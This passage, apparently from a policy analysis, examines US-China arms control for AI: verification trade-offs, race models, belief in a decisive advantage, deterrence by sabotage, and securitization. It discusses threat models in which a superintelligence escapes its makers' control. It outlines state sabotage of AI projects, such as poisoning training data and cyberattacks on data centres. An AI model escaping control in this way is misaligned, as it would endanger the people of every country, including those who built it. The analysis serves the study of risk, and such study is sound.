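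Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such questions, but by then satellites were supporting conventional forces as well as commercial services. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspectors would see could create "an unacceptable risk".

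Outsiders find it just as hard to tell civilian from military uses of nuclear technology, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accepted inspections anyway because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but did not raise fears about their other military secrets.

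Vaynman and Volpe place AI, along with cyber weapons and satellites, in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the software. They also expect armies and economies to depend on AI. They describe the obstacles to controlling it as "insurmountable".

That verdict is stronger than their evidence. Their dead zone contains only five cases, and one of them, biological weapons, led to a treaty, though one without a verification system. They also left out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity and propulsion, and AI is largely one of these. Their conclusion about AI is a reasonable extrapolation, but none of their cases tests it directly.

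The forecast also depends on what an agreement would limit. To check a cap on the size of training runs, outsiders would need to know only how much computing a run used, even if they never learn to tell a military model from a civilian one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a frontier training cluster is a physical installation with thousands of chips, a large power supply and a concentrated supply chain. This makes it easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. But it would be much more sensitive to inspect than a missile silo, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A size limit would therefore resemble limits on warships or aircraft more than limits on cyber weapons, at least while dangerous models need very large training runs. Daley warns that the link between a training run's size and the model's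 capability would weaken if training became more efficient or if models were improved by giving them more computing power when they answer questions.

### When inspection exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine the danger that inspections pose to the country that allows them. They model a state that might build weapons and a rival that wants to prevent it. In steps, their argument runs:

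1. Without a deal, the state arms to win better terms from its rival, and the rival may respond with more arms or war. Both are costly.
2. A deal avoids these costs, and the rival can use some of the savings to reward the state for its restraint.
3. The state may still be tempted to arm in secret, so the rival needs a good enough chance of catching it.
4. If satellites and spies provide that chance, the two can make a deal without inspections.
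5. If they do not, the state has to admit inspectors, who may also discover weak defences, the quality of other weapons or targets for an attack.
6. With enough of this information, the rival would do better to attack or to win an arms race than to keep the deal.
7. A deal is therefore possible only if inspections can be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing that much.

The mathematics makes the third step more precise. Leaving out a small discount for time, cheating does not pay if

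[p + t(1 − p)]S ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the next check, and t is the chance that monitoring catches it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for keeping the deal, which the cheat would lose. G is what the cheat would gain by succeeding, and c is the cost of trying.

Suppose that p is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and c is 1. Monitoring then has to catch an unfinished programme at least 62.5 percent of the time. If the prize G rises to 50, monitoring has to catch it at least 87.5 percent of the time. If any inspections able to catch more than 80 percent would reveal too much, the two states can make a deal when G is 40 but not when it is 50.

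The more powerful the forbidden technology, the more monitoring an agreement therefore needs, which makes limits on AI harder to agree on. But in this model, a powerful technology does not by itself rule out a deal. If monitoring revealed only cheating, the state could safely accept as much monitoring as its rival needed, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for hiding the weapons. That office also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

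Negotiators have sometimes found a way round the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 had narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

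Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), compare the cheating they expect from China with Germany's cheating under the Versailles Treaty. Coe and Vaynman draw a more hopeful lesson from the treaty, because British and French officials thought the Allies' intrusive supervision of German forces worked while it lasted. But Germany had just lost a war, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept supervision on those terms.

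### Monitoring AI

Daley applies this trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size, without having to stop any. To check the size of a run, a monitor might want to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. This information could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work. Daley assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a leader that expected this would not want to warn its rival.

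Better technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can help with both verification and espionage. A rival with good enough analysis could work out a laboratory's schedule by combining harmless-looking records of chip use with satellite images, hiring and publications. Daley describes how fear of such analysis could reinforce itself. The fear makes a country share less, the resulting uncertainty strengthens domestic opponents of the deal, and their demands for closer inspection increase the fear.

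Part of the answer may be a digital version of the missile sensor: chips that use cryptography to prove how much computing they have done without disclosing what it was for. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, according to Daley, but nobody has shown that such methods would work against a determined state.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could also help, by reporting only whether each side was complying. Both countries would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated it, which would be hard after US intelligence infiltrated the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. They also expect open societies to find arms control easier with each other than with closed ones. American AI companies publish a lot and face an inquisitive press, whereas China can keep more hidden, so both countries might consider an equal number of inspections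 unfair.

How much certainty about compliance a government requires is partly a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from seismology alone. The two sides settled that year for a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

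### Sullivan's five differences

In his January 2026 article for Asialink, Jake Sullivan accepts that the comparison with nuclear arms control has some merit but lists five ways in which AI is different:

- **Verification.** Missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, whereas algorithms are hard to count and their capabilities are hard to discern.
- **Dual use.** The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, while one AI model can both advance science and help to kill people.
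- **Source of the threat.** Nuclear arms control dealt mainly with states threatening each other, whereas AI risk also includes misuse by terrorists and loss of control.
- **Private developers.** Competing companies drive AI development in the United States, so more parties have to take part in discussions.
- **Uncertainty.** Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance, while governments broadly knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

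Vaynman and Volpe would agree about verification but explain the nuclear case differently. Outsiders could not easily tell peaceful nuclear work from military work, so inspectors had to go in. States tolerated these visits because the nuclear industry was isolated. If that is right, AI's spread through the economy is a bigger obstacle than the ambiguity of any single model.

Private developers complicate an agreement, as chemical companies did during negotiations on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, when they pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The treaty still included an intrusive inspection system. Uncertainty also makes it hard for either country to estimate what it would gain or lose from an agreement, although a treaty can include provisions for changing its terms.

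Agreement could be easier when the threat comes from a third party rather than from the other country. A limit that keeps dangerous models from terrorists benefits both countries, and one may not gain much more than the other. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, is a similar case. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a comparable understanding of what stability would mean.

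### What the theory rules out and what it permits

If Washington and Beijing care as much about relative power as they appear to, they are likely to reject any limit that weakens one of them much more than the other without compensation. Washington could reject a halt to frontier AI development for this reason, and Beijing could reject tighter chip controls. A ban on military AI could fail even if both wanted it, because verifying it would probably require each country to open up software its forces depend on. An unverified promise not to build an AI system that would give one side a decisive advantage would be even weaker, because the reward for breaking it would be so large.

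The two governments can still agree on measures that benefit both about equally and give neither much reason to cheat, such as warning each other about accidents. They can also limit conduct instead of capability, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. A rule against attacking hospitals with AI, for instance, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But a country can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Governments might accept that for a cyberattack, but a serious loss of control could leave them with no chance to respond.

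Limits on large training runs fall between these cases. Under the theory, the two countries could agree to them if they can balance what each gives up and if engineers can build a monitor that reveals the size of a run and very little else. The monitor would have to serve the same purpose at a data centre as the sensor did at a missile factory, even as the technology it monitors keeps changing.

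## How does belief in a decisive advantage raise the cost of restraint?

A government that expects AI to raise productivity gradually can accept a limit on it with moderate losses. It would expect to lose far more from the same limit if it believed the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Concern about relative gains is most extreme in this case, because the loser might never get a chance to catch up.

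### From Bostrom to *Superintelligence Strategy*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of a decisive advantage into the study of AI with *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly it arrives. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, it might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks. Rival technology projects are usually months or years apart, so the leader would probably complete this transition before anyone else began it. The leader could then use the world's only superintelligence to invent weapons and stop others from building a superintelligence. Bostrom thought a transition lasting decades would more likely leave several projects, with none dominant.

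Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into advice for the US government in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027. Companies would use this AI to do AI research and reach superintelligence roughly a year later, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Superintelligence would then speed up every field of science and technology, including weapons, until those who had it held "complete dominance over those who don't". Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies had to get there first. He added that racing would also serve safety, because a healthy lead would let them slow down near the end to make the AI safe.

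Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept much of this chain of reasoning but not the advice. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They distinguish two advantages a state could gain. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still fear the rival's nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down whatever the rival fired.

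All three accounts hold only if the lead grows faster than rivals can copy it, and complete dominance also requires a way round nuclear deterrence. The technology writer Dan Wang doubts that a lead would last, arguing in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow an American breakthrough quickly, just as the Soviet Union followed the United States to the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrence that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. These are good reasons to think a decisive advantage unlikely, but a government may not want to rely on them when its survival is at stake.

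### How much risk a bigger prize can justify

A simple calculation shows how much the belief matters. Suppose that a state's rival is holding back, and the state has to choose between holding back too and racing. Mutual restraint is worth S to the state. If it races, it wins a prize worth V unless it loses control of its AI, which costs C and happens with probability p. Racing is therefore worth (1 − p)V − pC, and the state prefers it as long as

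p < (V − S)/(V + C)

Let S be 40 and C be 500. If the state sees AI as a valuable but ordinary technology, V might be 100, and the state races only if the chance of losing control is below 10 percent. If it believes the winner will dominate the world, V might be 1,000, and it races at any risk below 64 percent. The state accepts more risk in the second case because it thinks it has more to win, even though the AI is no safer.

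The numbers are invented, and the second case describes a government that values dominance twice as much as avoiding a catastrophe. But the risk a government will tolerate rises with V, whatever the other values are. Hendrycks and his co-authors think real officials might likewise accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival.

They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who had to consider whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The highest chance he would accept was three in a million. With V at 100 and S at 40, a state would be that cautious only if C were about 20 million. Compton seems to have felt roughly this way, since he later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending the human race.

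### When the rival is already racing

Restraint looks worse still if the other side has not agreed to it. Suppose the rival is already racing and, racing alone, has a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the state stays out, it shares in the disaster in those cases and comes second in all the others, losing L. If it joins, it has an even chance of coming first, and p is now the chance that the two-sided race ends in disaster.

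If V and L are both 100, joining is the better choice as long as p is below 28 percent. If V is 1,000 and L is 400, the limit rises to about 89 percent. Staying out no longer protects the state, because it bears the risk its rival creates either way.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar example. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States does not. It considers a dominant China as bad as an uncontrolled AI. A government that puts national survival first will build the AI, even though the project endangers everyone.

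That 20 percent is a guess about another country's plans, and such guesses have been badly wrong before. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, but Germany never came close to building one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

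### What models of a race show

The calculations so far treat the risk as fixed, but a developer can usually lower it by going more slowly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team decides how much of its skill to give up for safety. The team with the most skill left builds the AI first, and the safer that team's approach, the smaller the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

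In the model, enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning. It ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Belief in a decisive advantage pushes enmity towards 1, because each team expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here e is enmity, n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With μ set at 1, the formulas for this case and two others give these chances of disaster:

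| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least. If they know each other's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3, it runs a 40 percent risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and a 70 percent risk when enmity is 1. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a bigger lead allows more caution. But belief in a decisive advantage, which makes the lead seem worth having, also raises enmity, and higher enmity lowers the level of safety that a given lead allows.

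The finding about information is less firm. In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors modeled races in which luck also affects who wins, and found that they are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In other races, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than only their own, because a rival that learns it is far behind competes less. Monitoring could therefore make a race safer if the outcome depends heavily on luck, but more dangerous if a slight lead decides it.

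*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they understand its dangers. It finds that safety research can raise the total risk. Suppose the most powerful version of a system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both countries find this too dangerous and use a weaker version with a 5 percent risk. Research then cuts the risk of the powerful version to 15 percent, which is low enough to tempt them into using it, and the total risk triples. Economists call this risk compensation. It can occur only while states are refraining from the riskiest technology, because if they would use it anyway, making it safer reduces the total risk.

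In the same model, whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the two countries are and how capable the one behind is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country waits, and the danger grows when it catches up. If they are very hostile and the country behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners to have any chance of winning, and the danger falls when it draws level. The United States and China look more like the second case, at least if both believe winning would bring a decisive advantage. A moderate American lead could then be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead.

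Countries can sometimes reach a deal even when the rewards of being first are high. A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), examines a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards are high, this works only if the gap between the two is moderate. A country that is nearly level presumably prefers to keep competing, and one that is far behind has little to offer.

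### The trap in racing for a decisive prize

The strongest objection to racing accepts the racers' own assumptions. Katzke and Futerman suppose that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. A country that sees its rival about to build superintelligence would then have good reason to attack before the system is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres.

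They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China has not grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States hides its progress. This would be very hard for a project that needs so many chips, so much power and so many researchers.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

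The last point is a central difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a lead large enough to allow time for safety work but not large enough to provoke an attack. Chinese theft of the research would also erase the lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to use force.

Their argument about loss of control is that an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so C rises along with V. If V is 1,000, raising C from 500 to 10,000 lowers the tolerated risk in the first calculation from 64 percent to just under 9 percent. The risk itself probably rises too, because a decisive lead would require very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to work out how to control the result. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few Americans in charge of it the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country.

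Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Neither gains by racing while the other holds back, so each would hold back if it were sure the other would. The task is then to provide that assurance, which is much easier than removing a temptation to cheat.

This works only if governments weigh the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do. A president who trusts American engineers to control the AI may put p at 2 percent, and then racing is the better choice even with C at 10,000. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification, since they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and integrated into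 the economy. Katzke and Futerman's description could fit a secret government compound, but it fits today's leading developers poorly, because they train their most capable models for paying customers.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each description fits. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how costly they think a catastrophe would be and how far apart they are, four things can happen:

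- Both pause because racing looks suicidal.
- Both race for fear of the other, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause but need to trust each other, as in Katzke and Futerman's account.
- The leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is more doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and his co-authors think the room for a pause is limited today but growing. They cite scientists' warnings and polls in which most Americans oppose building superintelligence before it is safe. But this evidence is mostly about experts and the public, and the model depends on what governments believe.

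### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect fear of sabotage to deter the two governments from seeking a strategic monopoly, even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to gain such a monopoly, its rivals would disable the project, because they would be in danger whether its makers controlled the AI or lost control of it.

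A rival could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then bomb the data centres. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult, because a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the stand-off stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends putting data centres far from cities and telling rivals which actions would provoke which responses.

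If the threat of sabotage worked, a country that held back would lose less, because it would give up only a project that others were going to wreck. But the sabotage would have to be very reliable. Suppose, in the first calculation, that it stops a racing state nine times out of ten and leaves that state with nothing. A state that values winning at 1,000 would still race at any risk below 40 percent. Sabotage would have to succeed 95 percent of the time to bring that threshold down to 13 percent. Fear of the war that might follow would deter some governments further.

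Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Rendall and his co-authors think it unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They draw on Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". A training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for the next chatbot, so the two sides could disagree about whether anyone had crossed a line. Rendall and his co-authors think a government might still take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. By then, however, it might be too late for sabotage to work.

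Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. But the sabotage in their own proposal requires a government to know which of its rival's projects are dangerous and how close they are to completion, and a government that knew this could also check much of what a moratorium would forbid. They also recommend inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Their scheme may describe what would happen if an agreement broke down, rather than offer an alternative to one.

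### Who in Washington believes it

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official statement of this belief in November 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The belief also appears in military education. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI.

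Some of the most explicit statements of this belief come from the AI industry. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and his co-authors note that technology companies do much of the lobbying about a race, and compare them with earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. The companies have something to gain, but that does not make them insincere, and Amodei's warnings about AI's dangers do little to help sell it.

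The White House constantly talks about winning, but it is unclear whether it means gaining a decisive advantage. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Biden administration saw a race the United States could lead but not necessarily win, while the Trump administration thinks it can and should win. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, describes a contest between two sets of products. The aim he gives, running American models on American hardware "all over the world", is about market share. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, went further in August 2025 and wrote that predictions of one model improving itself and leaving the others behind had been wrong.

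The easing of restrictions on H200 chip sales to China fits this reading better than Aschenbrenner's. The administration probably wants a large and lasting lead and would give up a good deal to get it, but it might not accept a double-digit risk of catastrophe.

### Does China seek AGI?

Werbach writes that AGI is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, who see AI as a means and not an end. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and his co-authors quote, goes further and concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Official Chinese policy mostly supports both views, since the "AI+" plan aims to spread AI through the economy.

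Werbach's claim about developers looks too strong, and the best evidence against it comes from Chinese companies. In 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and his co-authors report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this announcement to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that his company's goal is AGI.

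Alibaba's ambitions, however, are not the Chinese state's strategy, and promising superintelligence helps the company sell cloud computing. Official language is also hard to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Neither reading shows that Chinese leaders expect a decisive advantage.

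Judging by public evidence, China wants very capable AI, and some of its companies want AGI, but its government is probably not racing to build a superintelligence to dominate the United States. Confidence in this conclusion should be only moderate, because a secret programme would leave less evidence. Rendall et al. observe that neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, though the American chip rule of November 2026 and China's draft export controls are small steps in that direction. Rendall et al. also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

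## What happens once AI is framed as national security?

If American talk of a race can push China into one, the way leaders describe AI affects what they can later agree to. Securitization theory offers one explanation of how. An issue is securitized when people come to accept it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver set out the idea in 1995 and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account:

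1. A speaker with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the state.
2. The speaker calls for measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules.
3. An audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the claim.
4. The measures go ahead, and the issue takes priority over others instead of competing with them for money and attention.

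If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has only attempted securitization.

The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) imagines a country whose coal power plant kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the country instead fired a missile that killed five, bombing the launch site would be a serious option, even though fewer people had died.

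Officials can also treat something as a security matter without declaring an emergency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes talk of threats from talk of risks. A threat usually comes from an enemy and calls for extraordinary action, while a risk comes from conditions that could cause harm and calls for precautions such as safety margins.

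### Speakers and audiences in the United States

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American documents and statements by theme and found talk of both regulation and militarization. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20 percent of the coded passages and militarization for under 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, regulation accounted for 3 percent and militarization for 11 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The most likely reason for the difference is that the president and the commission had different jobs.

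The White House moved closer to the commission's language in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Trump names China as the danger and American dominance as what needs protecting. Politicians in both parties largely accept this. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. Export controls on chips are the clearest exceptional measure to follow from framing AI as national security.

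But legislators can accept that China is a threat and still reject a measure meant to address it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The race argument had failed to persuade the Senate, so that December Trump issued an executive order, which did not need its votes, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

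### Speakers and audiences in China

The Chinese government does not need to win a vote, so its audience is less obvious. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Beijing needs their efforts to build an AI industry, even if it can overrule any of them. Zeng traces the appeal of security language to old anxieties about China's technological weakness, the party's concern for its own rule and tension with other great powers. Zeng also warns that this language could turn China inwards and damage the industry it is meant to promote.

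In China, protecting national security therefore partly means protecting the regime. Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) describes how the chatbot's success raised fears that China was falling behind and that generative AI could undermine the official ideology. Beijing responded with rules on generative AI to preserve domestic stability.

The two fears pull regulation in opposite directions. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts, China's final rules of July 2023 dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing before release, partly to help the industry. They kept security assessments, the filing of algorithms with the authorities and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". So framing AI as national security does not always lead to deregulation. In China it has helped justify some of the world's most detailed AI rules, though these mainly protect the party's control over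 information.

Security is also only part of Chinese policy. Zeng argues in a later book that economic priorities matter more and that policy has no unified direction. Forsyth, in *Book Review*, finds strong evidence that the policy has many aims, but is less persuaded that it lacks unity. If Zeng is right about the economic priorities, Beijing may have more room to accept a limit than its language suggests, as long as the limit does not interfere with the "AI+" plan.

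### What official texts mean by "safety"

Even when governments use the same words, they may not be worried about the same thing. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023–2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 terms through each set of texts and counted which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair of terms:

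score = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x,y)

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x,y) is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours, which they take to show how each government exercises power over AI.

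| | Terms closest to "safety" | Terms with the best-connected neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | health (0.52), security (0.32) | conformity assessment, certification bodies |
| **United States** | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | education, employment, finance |
| **China** | stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | AI-generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure to keep stable. They think talks fail because governments are regulating different things under one name.

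Some of the scores are based on very little text. A word that appears once falls into 15 windows, as "robustness" and "reliability" each do in the American texts, so each probably appears only once. By contrast, "health" appears 83 times in the European texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes a link with political stability more likely from the start. The American results also partly describe a policy that no longer exists, because Trump has revoked Biden's order.

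Guo and Zhang also claim that their findings undermine the idea that the US and China are competing over a single asset. This goes too far, since American and Chinese companies compete for the same chips and customers. The findings do seem to support the narrower conclusion that a joint promise of "AI safety" could mean reliable software to one side and social order to the other. Negotiators would do better to name particular events, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

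### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

A speaker can also say that something larger than the state is under threat, such as a civilisation, an ideology or humanity. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver called this macrosecuritization. It groups many smaller security concerns under a single danger. During the Cold War, for example, governments treated local conflicts as part of a struggle over communism.

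Scientists often describe AI as a danger to all of humanity. In 2023, many leading researchers signed a Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also warns of disaster but mostly presents China as the threat. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three concern the race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone.

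The late Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why appeals to protect humanity usually lose to appeals to protect the nation. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, his dissertation covers the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree that the danger comes first. They fail to agree when fear of each other outweighs fear of the danger. Sears names three influences on this:

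- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much power domestic groups have over the state's decisions, and what they want
- what political leaders believe about the threats

Three factors probably favour framing AI as a matter of national security. The gap between American and Chinese models is small enough for each side to fear sudden changes. American AI companies have money, access to officials and an interest in describing AI development as a race, while the scientists who warn of extinction have mainly their reputations. Trump and Xi both describe AI as a field that their country must lead.

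However, an atomic bomb endangered its owner mainly by provoking an enemy or through an accident, whereas an AI that escaped control could harm the country that built it even without an enemy. A government that cares only about its own nation therefore has a reason for caution that American and Soviet leaders lacked in 1946.

Failure is not inevitable either. Sears examined ten dangers elsewhere, and Deogin lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. But in some of these cases the great powers had to give up little. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, when it had a nuclear arsenal to rely on. Few leaders in Washington or Beijing think they could replace advanced AI so easily.

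The longer states wait to limit AI, the harder it could become. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the atomic bomb to examine how states adopt a dangerous technology and then become locked into it. If armies and economies come to depend on AI, governments could stop even considering limits that are only unpopular today.

### What the national frame does to limits

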